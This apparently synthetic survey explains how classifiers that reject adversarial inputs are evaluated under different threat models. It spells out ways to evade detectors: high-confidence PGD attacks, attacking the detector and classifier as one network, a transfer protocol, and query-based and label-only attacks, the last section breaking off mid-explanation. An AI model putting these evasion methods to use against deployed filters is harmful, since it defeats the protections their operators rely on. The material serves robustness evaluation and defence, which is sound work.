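# Threat models and attacker knowledge in testing classifiers that reject adversarial inputs

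## Classifiers that can reject an input, and the attacks they face

A classifier with a reject option is a machine-learning model that can either assign an input to one of the classes it knows or decline to classify it. A rejected photograph, for example, can be sent to a person or trigger a cautious fallback. The engineer C. K. Chow studied the idea decades before deep learning, for inputs too blurred or ambiguous to classify. More recently, researchers have used it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Neural networks that classify altered inputs correctly have proved very hard to build, and rejecting such inputs may not be easier, though it seems to be. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten then-recent schemes for detecting adversarial images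 and evaded all of them.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes a classifier that can reject inputs as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1,\dots,C\} \cup \{\bot\}$. The function takes a list of $n$ numbers (pixel values, for an image) and returns either one of $C$ class labels or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "rejected". In practice, the function has several parts. The *bare model* is the classifier without the ability to reject. The *rejection stage* is the rule or second model that determines whether the bare model's answer is returned. A rejection stage that is a separate test for adversarial inputs is called a *detector*. The *full pipeline* is everything between the input and the final output, including any preprocessing.

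A system can respond to an attacked input in three ways. It may accept the input and answer correctly, in which case the attack has failed. It may accept it and answer wrongly, which is usually what the attacker wants. Or it may reject it, and whether that counts as an error depends on how much harm a rejection does. Tramèr's measure doesn't count rejecting an altered input as an error. It does count rejecting a clean one, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would appear perfectly robust. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) are more concerned about rejections. They agree that a self-driving car is often safer abstaining than guessing, but note that a car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign may be unable to decide how to react and may need a human to step in.

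### Kinds of rejection stage

The simplest rejection stage uses only the classifier's confidence. A neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The input is rejected if the largest probability is too low. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states that a stricter cut-off should lower the error rate among the answers given but increase the number of refusals. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the network on attacked images to spread its probability more evenly over the classes as the image moves away from the clean original, so that attacks would have low confidence.

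Other designers add a class for adversarial inputs, so a classifier for ten digits gets an eleventh label. In the version by Grosse and colleagues that Carlini and Wagner tested, the designers train an ordinary classifier, generate adversarial images against it, give those images the new label, and train a second classifier on the clean and adversarial images together.

A separate detector network can reject inputs without changing the original classifier. It can be a binary classifier that labels each input as clean or attacked. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, instead use a "verifier" that starts as a copy of the classifier and then learns to recover the true label of attacked images. The rejection score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier chose. If the classifier answers "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability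 of 3%, the score is 0.97 and the input is likely to be rejected.

Statistical tests on internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes at each layer, assume that an attacked image produces unusual activations even when its pixels look normal. One such statistic, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances from an input's activations to those of its nearest neighbours among clean examples. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a newer test that counts how many of a chosen set of attack-related features an image activates inside a model that handles both images and text.

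Finally, a system can reject an input when its predictions for that input disagree. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, call this family "prediction consistency". The best-known example, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, for instance with fewer colour levels. Some designs run one network several times with random variations, and others use several networks. The detector in *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) combines several models and flags an input if it fails any of three tests.

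### Setting the threshold

All of these can produce a rejection score, and the system refuses any input whose score is above a threshold. (For the confidence rule, the score can be one minus the largest probability.) Designers rarely know what attacks will come, so they commonly set the threshold using only clean (unattacked) data. They score a batch of clean images that they kept out of training and put the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of the batch scores above it. The fraction of clean inputs that the system rejects is called the *false positive rate*. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use this method with a separate threshold for each predicted class, and they measured average false positive rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on fresh test images from three datasets.

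At a false rejection rate of 5%, a service that handles 10,000 clean photographs and 20 attacked ones in a day will refuse about 500 of the clean ones. Even if it catches every attack, about 96% of its refusals will be false alarms. If a refused clean input counts as an error, accuracy on clean inputs cannot exceed 95%, however accurate the model is without rejection.

When a clean image scores higher than an attacked one, raising the threshold to accept the clean image also lets the attack through, as *VoteAlign* (2026) explains. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, and designers choose quite different false positive rates. Stutz and colleagues allow at most 1% of correctly classified clean images to be rejected, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* gives 2% as an example, and *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences* goes up to 10%.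 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between the detection rate and the false positive rate at every threshold. Stutz and colleagues use the term "false positive rate" differently, for the share of attacks that get accepted, because they treat clean images as the "positives".

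The rate also holds only for data like the calibration batch. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector on simulated physics events and then ran it on real ones. The detector flagged a fraction of the real, unattacked events as adversarial, and the paper concluded that one cannot assume all real clean data behave like simulated data.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Carlini and Wagner call an input natural if nobody has tampered with it. If the classifier labels a natural input $x$ correctly, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when it is close to $x$ but gets a different label. The attack is *targeted* if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do.

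The *perturbation budget*, usually written $\epsilon$, defines how close the altered input must stay to the original. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the most common one for this dataset, lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels. A typical $L_2$ budget is 0.5, which is enough to shift one value by half its range or all of them by a little over 2 levels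 each. Neither budget allows every change that the other does, because the $L_2$ budget permits a larger shift in a single value, while shifting every value by 8 levels moves the image an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7.

Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, and that surviving small pixel changes doesn't show that a system would survive a realistic attacker. They defend the setting because a system that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against such an attacker.

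### How an attack is computed

Most of the evidence about image classifiers comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard method. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and repeats three steps.

1. Gradient: compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
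2. Step: move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: wherever the image now lies outside the budget, pull it back to the nearest allowed point.

For an $L_\infty$ budget the whole loop fits in a line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 108.

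The attack can start from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester restarts it from many such points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But they tested models without a rejection stage and maximised the usual training loss, and an attacker facing a rejection stage should maximise a different objective.

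PGD can also fail because of poor settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is highly confident. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four breaks it. It found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models.

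Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it works well for classifiers that have no rejection stage. However, it counts any wrong label within the perturbation budget as a success, without checking whether a rejection stage would have caught the input.

### Past the boundary, and well past it

That omission can greatly affect test results. For example, a classifier might tell dogs from cats and reject any image whose top probability is below 70%, which is a threshold of 0.3 on the rejection score. With two classes, the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the cat logit minus the dog logit. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog and stops as soon as the label flips, $g$ is tiny, say 0.04. The classifier then reports "cat" at 51%, and the system rejects the image. A test that used only attacks like this one would make the defence look flawless.

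An attacker who knows the rule runs the same loop a little longer to widen the lead, which may reach 3.5 without exceeding the budget. The classifier then reports "cat" at 97%, perhaps a higher confidence than it gives many real photographs of cats. The system accepts the answer, as it would for any lead above 0.85.

*Closing the Gap* (2023) notes that genuine inputs rarely get low confidence, so a system can reject everything near the boundary between two classes while losing few genuine inputs. But an attacker can also produce adversarial examples away from the boundary. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 has a parameter, $\kappa$, that sets how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. Setting $\kappa$ to zero yields low-confidence adversarial examples, and raising it yields high-confidence ones.

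High-confidence attacks can also fool detectors that don't use the classifier's confidence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tests a detector based on the LID statistic. LID's inventors had argued that it detects adversarial examples robustly, though they did not intend it as a defence. High-confidence attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, just under 4 pixel levels out of 255, cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector labelled 97% of the attacked images benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images, even though the attack used no knowledge of the detector. *ML-LOO* (2019) reported that LID and two other detectors performed poorly against attacks whose mix of confidence levels resembled that of clean images.

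An attacker who keeps changing an input to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class may run out of budget first. Rejection stages rest on the hope that confident wrong answers require larger changes than hesitant ones, and larger than the budget allows. Stutz and colleagues built their training method on this idea and tested it in 2019 with attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class. The results were mixed. With a budget of 0.03 on photographs of house numbers, the error rate among inputs that could get past the threshold was 39.1%, against 56.0% for a network trained only on attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 their method did worse than that baseline, with 68.4% against 62.7%.

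### The parts of a threat model

Whether the dog-and-cat defence works therefore depends on the attacker. A *threat model* is a written description of the attacker being considered. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For systems that reject inputs, it helps to split capabilities further into access and budget.

The attacker's goal may be to get any wrong answer accepted, or one particular wrong answer. In malware detection, for example, the defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. The attacker may also want inputs to be rejected, if they gain from making the system unusable. The attacker's knowledge covers the design, parameters and training data of both the classifier and the rejection stage. It ranges from being unaware that the rejection stage exists to knowing all its parameters. Access covers the inputs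 the attacker can submit and the outputs they can see, which might be full probabilities, only a label, or only whether the input was rejected.

An attacker's budget is primarily the perturbation budget, but some papers add other limits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists caps on queries, computing resources and time among the assumptions to state. A cap on queries can reflect a real constraint, such as a service that blocks heavy users. Caps on computing are harder to justify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects artificial ones, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

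Changing any part of the threat model changes what the attack success rate measures, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across threat models. A usable robustness claim for a classifier that cannot reject inputs includes its accuracy, the norm and size of the perturbation budget, and what the attacker knows. For a classifier that can reject inputs, the claim must also include the false positive rate at the chosen threshold and whether the attacker's knowledge includes the rejection stage.

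## What the attacker is assumed to know

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers who differ in what they know about the detector. The *zero-knowledge attacker* doesn't know a detector exists and computes adversarial examples against the classifier alone. The *limited-knowledge attacker* knows the kind of detector and its training procedure, but not its parameters or exact training data. The *perfect-knowledge attacker* also knows the parameters, and can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

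Carlini and Wagner credited this scheme to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013. The 2013 scheme has only two levels and concerns a single classifier with no detector, such as a program that sorts PDF files into harmless and malicious. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the classifier's features, its type and the trained model. An attacker with limited knowledge knows only the features and the type, so they must collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it and attack that. If the real system will label the attacker's data, the substitute can learn to copy its decisions. Carlini and Wagner applied both levels to the detector and added a third, for an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists.

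### What "white-box" can leave out

As a result, the same words now describe quite different attackers. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) point out in *When Not to Classify* that Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier's structure and all of its parameters. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use "zero-knowledge" for an outsider who can only send inputs and see the answers. They add that even this outsider knows what the system is for, and so has a fair idea of what data went into it.

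"White-box" causes more trouble because authors often use it as a mark of a thorough test. It means the attacker can see inside the system, but authors disagree about what counts as part of the system. Aldahdooh and colleagues apply the term to the classifier and rate knowledge of the detector on a separate scale. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) applies the term to the whole system and includes adaptive attacks that account for any defenses.

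| Term | Used by | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the rejection stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | Complete | None |
| Zero-knowledge | Biggio and Roli | Its task, and answers to queries | Not part of the definition |
| White-box | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Complete | Rated separately |
| White-box | NIST | Complete | Complete |

A designer can therefore truthfully report that a detector caught 98% of white-box attacks even if none of those attacks took the detector into account. The term "gray-box" is even vaguer. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data but not the architecture, while NIST also uses it for one who has the architecture but not the parameters, or the whole model but not the training data.

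### Stating knowledge item by item

An evaluation can state the attacker's knowledge as a list. Biggio and Roli write this list for a classifier as $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, where the terms are the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker has to estimate, so an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but trains a substitute on their own data has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. The same kind of list works for a rejection stage, and an evaluation should cover at least six items.

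- Existence: does the attacker know that the system can reject inputs? If not, they have no reason to do more than change the label.
- Type: do they know what the rejection stage measures, such as confidence, activations or disagreement between predictions? This determines what an attack has to imitate.
- Parameters: do they have the trained detector itself? With it, they can compute how each pixel affects the rejection score.
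- Threshold: do they know at what score the system starts to reject?
- Training data: do they have the data that the designers used for the detector, or only similar data?
- Random seed: if the system uses random numbers, does the attacker know which ones it will draw?

These items matter to different degrees, and the threshold probably matters less than one would expect. One of the ten detectors, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how typical an image's activations are of the classifier's chosen class. Carlini and Wagner attacked it by seeking images that scored better than half the training images. A system that rejected such an image would also have to reject about half of its clean inputs, so the attack would get past any practical threshold. Hiding the training data didn't help this detector either. The attack used a random sample of only 100 training images. When Carlini and Wagner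 gave the attacker 5% of the data and the defender the other 95%, the attack still worked on images of handwritten digits, with changes no larger than before.

For the random seed, the statement should specify when the system draws its random numbers. If it draws new ones for every input, nobody can know them in advance, so it is fair to withhold them from the attacker, but the attacker should still know how the system generates them. Numbers that the designers drew once and stored are parameters like any others, so a perfect-knowledge attacker has them.

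Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, would add the image's true label to the list of what the attacker is assumed to know. Nearly all tests assume the attacker knows it. But an automated attacker who intercepts other people's images on their way to the classifier does not know the true label, so the attack may change a wrong answer into the right one. This matters most when the classifier already makes many mistakes.

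### Ten detectors at three levels of knowledge

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner attribute this mostly to weak attacks in the original tests. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the activations of an inner layer, caught 99% of the images from two older, simpler attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. Another detector, by Li and Li, applies a chain of tests and rejects an image that fails any of them. In the original experiments, the first test caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, it caught 62% with a false positive rate of 37%. The whole chain had a false positive rate of 92%.

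The perfect-knowledge results need a different measure. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed perturbation budget and looks for the smallest change that works, so a detector helps to the extent that it forces a larger change. By this measure, five of the ten detectors made no difference, three made a small one, and two helped only on simple data. Metzen's detector raised the mean $L_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still couldn't tell the altered images from the originals. Feinman's raised it from 2.05 to 3.81 on the digits, which is enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, Feinman's detector was useless even against the zero-knowledge attacker, since it scored 80% of the attacked images as *more* typical than the originals.

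An attacker may need to learn very little to evade a detector, as one by Hendrycks and Gimpel shows. It checks for changes in directions along which natural images hardly vary, and it caught zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that this worked because the pixels around the edge of a clean digit are almost always completely black, while ordinary attacks turn them slightly grey. An attacker who learns this can evade the detector by avoiding changes in the directions it checks. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images.

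### One detector at all three levels

The detector of Grosse and colleagues, with its eleventh label for adversarial digits, had one of the best zero-knowledge results in the study and kept almost none of that advantage at the other levels. Carlini and Wagner trained it on images from their own attack, then attacked the bare model again using digits that the detector had not seen. It caught 98.5% of the attacks and classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. A paper that stopped there would have had a very strong result to report, at least for digits. (On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images, though Grosse and colleagues had made no claim about that dataset.)

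With perfect knowledge, the attacker runs the same attack on the eleven-label network instead of the bare model. The attacker only has to avoid one more label, because an image that the network confidently classifies as a 3 is not classified as adversarial. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean distance from the original rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing every pixel of the digit by about 0.08 instead of 0.07. A variant by Gong and colleagues, which uses a separate detector network instead of the extra label, did about as well against zero-knowledge attacks, catching 98% of them. It caught none from an attacker who combined the two networks into a single function, and the mean distance for those attacks was 2.31.

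For the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner relied on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool another. Other testers can easily reuse their four-step protocol.

1. Split the training data in half, one half for the attacker and one for the defender.
2. Train a complete copy of the defence on each half, following the same recipe.
3. Give the attacker everything about their own copy, and let them run the perfect-knowledge attack on it.
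4. Try the resulting images on the defender's copy, which the attacker has never seen.

The attack on Grosse's detector succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distance of 5.3. As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner also ran the protocol on two copies of the undefended model, where 98% of the attacks again succeeded, at a mean distance of 5.1. Hiding the parameters forced the attacker to make changes more than twice as large as in a direct attack, but nearly all of that increase also occurred without the detector. Adding the detector raised the mean distance by only 4%.

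When the detector is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker the real classifier and hide only the detector, because the purpose is to measure what the detector adds. They tested Metzen's detector this way on images of digits. Of the images that only just fooled the attacker's own copy of the detector, 84% also got past the real one. High-confidence images got past it 98% of the time but needed 28% more distortion.

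A limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector can already beat it, one who knows more can use the same attack. If an attacker with every parameter can't beat it, one who has to guess the parameters shouldn't be able to either. This second point assumes that the perfect-knowledge attack was well built, which is probably false if a transfer attack works where the perfect-knowledge attack failed.

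### The case for a secret detector

Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers must show that an attacker who is aware of the defence can't evade it. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis think this requirement is too strict. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, down to the threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attacker, and they suspect that a good defence may be impossible under those terms, even in theory. They argue that if a defence is not public, only an insider would have such knowledge, and organisations have other ways of dealing with insiders, such as restricting and monitoring access. They also complain that the requirement ignores false positives. That seems unfair, since Carlini and Wagner asked designers in the same paper to report how many attacks they catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

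Miller and colleagues prefer to assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. They argue that the classifier is easier to guess because people generally know which type works best for a given task. An attacker with suitable data can train a similar classifier, or can query the real one and copy its answers. Detectors are harder to guess because they come in many kinds with no agreed standard. An attacker may also have no way to query the detector, and Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown that attacks on a substitute detector transfer well to the real one.

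Parts of Miller and colleagues' argument don't hold up. Carlini and Wagner had reported two years earlier that attacks built against a copy of a detector can also work on the original, for Metzen's detector among others. Miller and colleagues could answer that the attacker in those tests already knew what kind of detector to copy. That is true, but it implies that only the detector's type is worth hiding, not its parameters. Their point about queries also depends on a condition given in a footnote, that the system must not return "don't know" when it detects an attack, because each such answer gives the attacker information about the detector. A classifier with an open reject option does return that answer, so the argument fits systems that raise a silent alarm much better than systems that visibly refuse.

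Miller and colleagues also measured how much secrecy helped their own anomaly detector, using attacks of increasing strength on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect, so the attacker does best at an intermediate strength. At that point, about 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker didn't know about the detector and about 25% when the attacker did. This gap is much smaller than for Grosse's detector, and one could fairly call the detector useful in both cases, but a designer who reported only the first figure would have understated the risk by about half. Miller and colleagues add that the detector makes successful attacks take more computation, but an attack on the classifier alone took them only 0.72 seconds per image, so a much slower attack could still be practical.

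Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, openly relied on the attacker not knowing about their detector. The detector removes noise from an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. They suggested that a user could add it "stealthily" to a publicly available model, so that an attacker would know the model perfectly but not know about the detector. Under those conditions, it caught 95% of more than 21,000 adversarial images. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 67% of the time. Liang and colleagues presented the 67% figure as a good result because many other detectors had done worse against such attackers.

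### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard reply to arguments for secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that many people have to know how a system works, equipment gets captured, and a leaked design can't be made secret again, but a key is short and random, and its owner can replace it in minutes.

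Detectors leak in the same ways as classifiers. Engineers take their knowledge of a detector with them when they change jobs, and an attacker who has a phone or car also has any detector inside it. Withholding the code gives little protection. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. The designers of seven had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those from the published descriptions. Miller and colleagues accept that obscurity is unreliable protection for the classifier, but they don't extend the point to the detector.

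It's less clear what would serve as the key. The transfer results suggest that the detector's trained parameters would make a poor one, even though they are numerous, partly random, and replaceable by training again, because the attacker can train another detector on different data and produce images that fool both. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are more promising. The only detector that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken used them, though their attack still beat it 98% of the time on digits. Miller and colleagues propose a similar system that picks one of several detectors at random for each input, but they concede that the attacker can respond by sending several versions of the image.

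### What attackers know in practice

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers and doesn't predict what a typical attacker will know. The best-known attempt to find out is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a phishing detector that a security company runs for its customers. In July 2022, the detector returned uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small number of the rest and found evasion tricks that were decades old.

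In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. In neighbouring areas, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders have no access to the internals of a network intrusion detector, and that such systems aren't built to answer their queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts documented "real-world" attacks into categories, including one for attacks that academics carried out with no malicious purpose.

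This evidence is incomplete because incident databases contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and the phishing pages came from cases where the detector had low confidence. An attacker who knew the detector well would aim for pages that it accepts with high confidence, and those would never have reached the analysts. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "we cannot prove it (yet)". Almost all of the cases also come from phishing, spam and malware, so they are weak evidence about attacks on image classifiers.

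An attacker can adapt to a defence without gradients or any inside information. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their messages inside images in 2005, after filters got better at analysing text. Defenders responded with software that recognised known spam images or extracted the text from new ones, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat it. The spammers presumably never saw the filters' code, but they could tell what kind of defence they faced from which messages got through, which puts them close to the limited-knowledge attacker. Attackers learn much less from some systems. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and it doesn't respond immediately, so a sender may not realise that a model is involved.

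Even researchers who insist on perfect-knowledge tests mostly agree that perfect knowledge is rare. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware on Android phones, calls it unlikely in practice but tests it anyway, because it gives an upper limit on the damage and a reference point for the other results. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and justifies white-box analysis as a test of the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude instead that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, since those attackers are more common.

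### Claims about a deployment and claims about a method

Both positions can be right, because they suit different claims. A company that runs a detector may want to claim that its service withstands attacks from people who know nothing about the detector. This claim about a deployment can be true and useful, and tests at the zero- and limited-knowledge levels are good evidence for it. But it holds only while information about the detector stays secret, so the company should state what it keeps secret, who has access, and how the system would perform if that information got out. Measuring that performance requires a perfect-knowledge test, which the company can run internally without publishing anything.

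A research paper usually claims that anyone who builds the detector as described will get a certain level of protection. Once the paper is published, everyone can read what type of detector it is and how to train it, so the weakest attacker that the claim can reasonably assume is one with limited knowledge. If the designers also release the trained detector, as they often should so that others can check their work, the claim has to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge.

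Liang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of claim. They motivated their main test with an attacker who is unaware of the detector, but published the detector's source code with the same paper. An attacker who has read the paper can, as a precaution, make images that survive the noise removal, even without knowing whether a particular service uses the detector. The 67% figure is therefore the one to judge the method by. The 95% detection rate would apply to a service whose attackers had never thought of such a detector.

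### A model threat statement

Suppose a research group publishes a defence for a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into 40 classes. A small detector network computes a score from the classifier's activations. To make attacks harder, the system scores ten copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise, and averages the results. It rejects the photograph if the average is above 0.62, the 95th percentile of the average scores for a batch of clean photographs. The group's threat statement could read as follows.

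> The main claim applies to anyone who runs the published method. The attacker starts with a photograph that the system accepts and labels correctly, and knows the true label. The attack succeeds if the system accepts the altered photograph under any wrong label. The claim does not cover attacks that try to get a sign rejected. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They know how the detector works, and they have the parameters and training data of both networks, the threshold of 0.62, and the type and strength of the noise. They do not have the random numbers, which the system draws afresh for each photograph. They can run their own copy of the full pipeline with no limit on runs or computing time. At this threshold, the system rejects 5.2% of clean test photographs. A second claim covers only operators who keep the detector's parameters and training data private. This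 attacker has the classifier, the threshold and a full description of the detector. They train a substitute detector on a separate set of photographs of the same size and quality, attack that, and try the results on the real system. If the parameters leak, only the main claim applies.

The group would report a success rate for each claim. For the second claim, it would also run the transfer attack on the model without the detector, to separate the protection the detector adds from the protection any model gets from being hidden from the attacker. The group makes no zero-knowledge claim, because attackers can learn about the detector from the paper. The zero-knowledge attack is still worth running first, since it takes little effort and a detector that fails it needs no further testing.

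## What an attacker can learn by sending queries

Many attackers can't download the model they want to fool, but they can send it inputs and see what it returns, which researchers call *query access*. Photo services, content filters and fraud checks take inputs from strangers and return answers, so an attacker can try one altered input after another. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the system returns and how many inputs they can send.

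### What each kind of answer reveals

Two design choices matter most here: whether answers come with a score, and whether senders find out that the system rejected their input.

An attacker learns the most when the system returns scores. In an attack called NES, an attacker who can see the probability of "cat" adds a little random noise to an image, notes whether the probability rises, and repeats. Averaging the noise patterns, each weighted by its effect, gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can then use in PGD. If the system returns only labels, NES has to estimate each score by sending a cluster of nearby images and counting how many get each label. With the default settings in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), one score takes 50 queries and one gradient estimate takes 200. The paper's label-only attacks on CIFAR-10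 needed about 325,000 queries per image. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports about 900 queries for the score-based version, with the same dataset and perturbation budget.

An explicit "rejected" carries less information than a score, but it reveals something about the rejection stage, which is why Miller and colleagues advise against returning one. With a silent alarm, the system returns the classifier's label as usual, logs the input, and responds later. The attacker learns nothing about the detector unless the consequences reveal its decision. For example, someone who uploads a forbidden picture can check whether it stays up.

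Hiding rejections from attackers also hides them from honest users. People whose clean photographs the system wrongly marked as suspect would get an ordinary-looking answer and have no reason to retake the photograph or ask a person. Elsewhere in their survey, Miller and colleagues recommend a "don't know" category, because some attacked images are ambiguous even to humans. A rejection stage based on confidence can't distinguish blurred inputs from attacks, so it couldn't show "don't know" for blurred inputs while hiding it for attacks.

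Feng and colleagues considered a different way to disguise rejections, in which the system answers suspicious queries with random labels. They point out that an attacker could detect this by studying the distribution of answers. Worse, someone who sends the same clean photograph twice might get a wrong label the second time, and so obtain an adversarial example without perturbing the image.

### Following a boundary with yes-or-no answers

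A *decision-based attack* uses only the final answer. Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants the system to label it "cat". Most such attacks follow roughly this pattern:

1. Start from a real photograph of a cat. It already gets the label the attacker wants, but it looks nothing like the dog.
2. Blend the two photographs and search for the point where the label changes. If the halfway blend is still "cat", try one closer to the dog; if not, go back towards the cat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance.
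3. Take a small random step sideways, at right angles to the line towards the dog, and keep it if the answer is still "cat".
4. Take a small step towards the dog, and keep that too if the answer is still "cat".
5. Repeat the last two steps until the image is within the perturbation budget of the original dog.

Later attacks choose the sideways step more carefully. HopSkipJump tries $n$ random directions $r_i$ from a point on the boundary and records $z_i = +1$ if the answer is still "cat" and $-1$ if it isn't. The average

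$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i r_i$$

points roughly into the "cat" region, so the attacker gets a crude gradient from yes-or-no answers.

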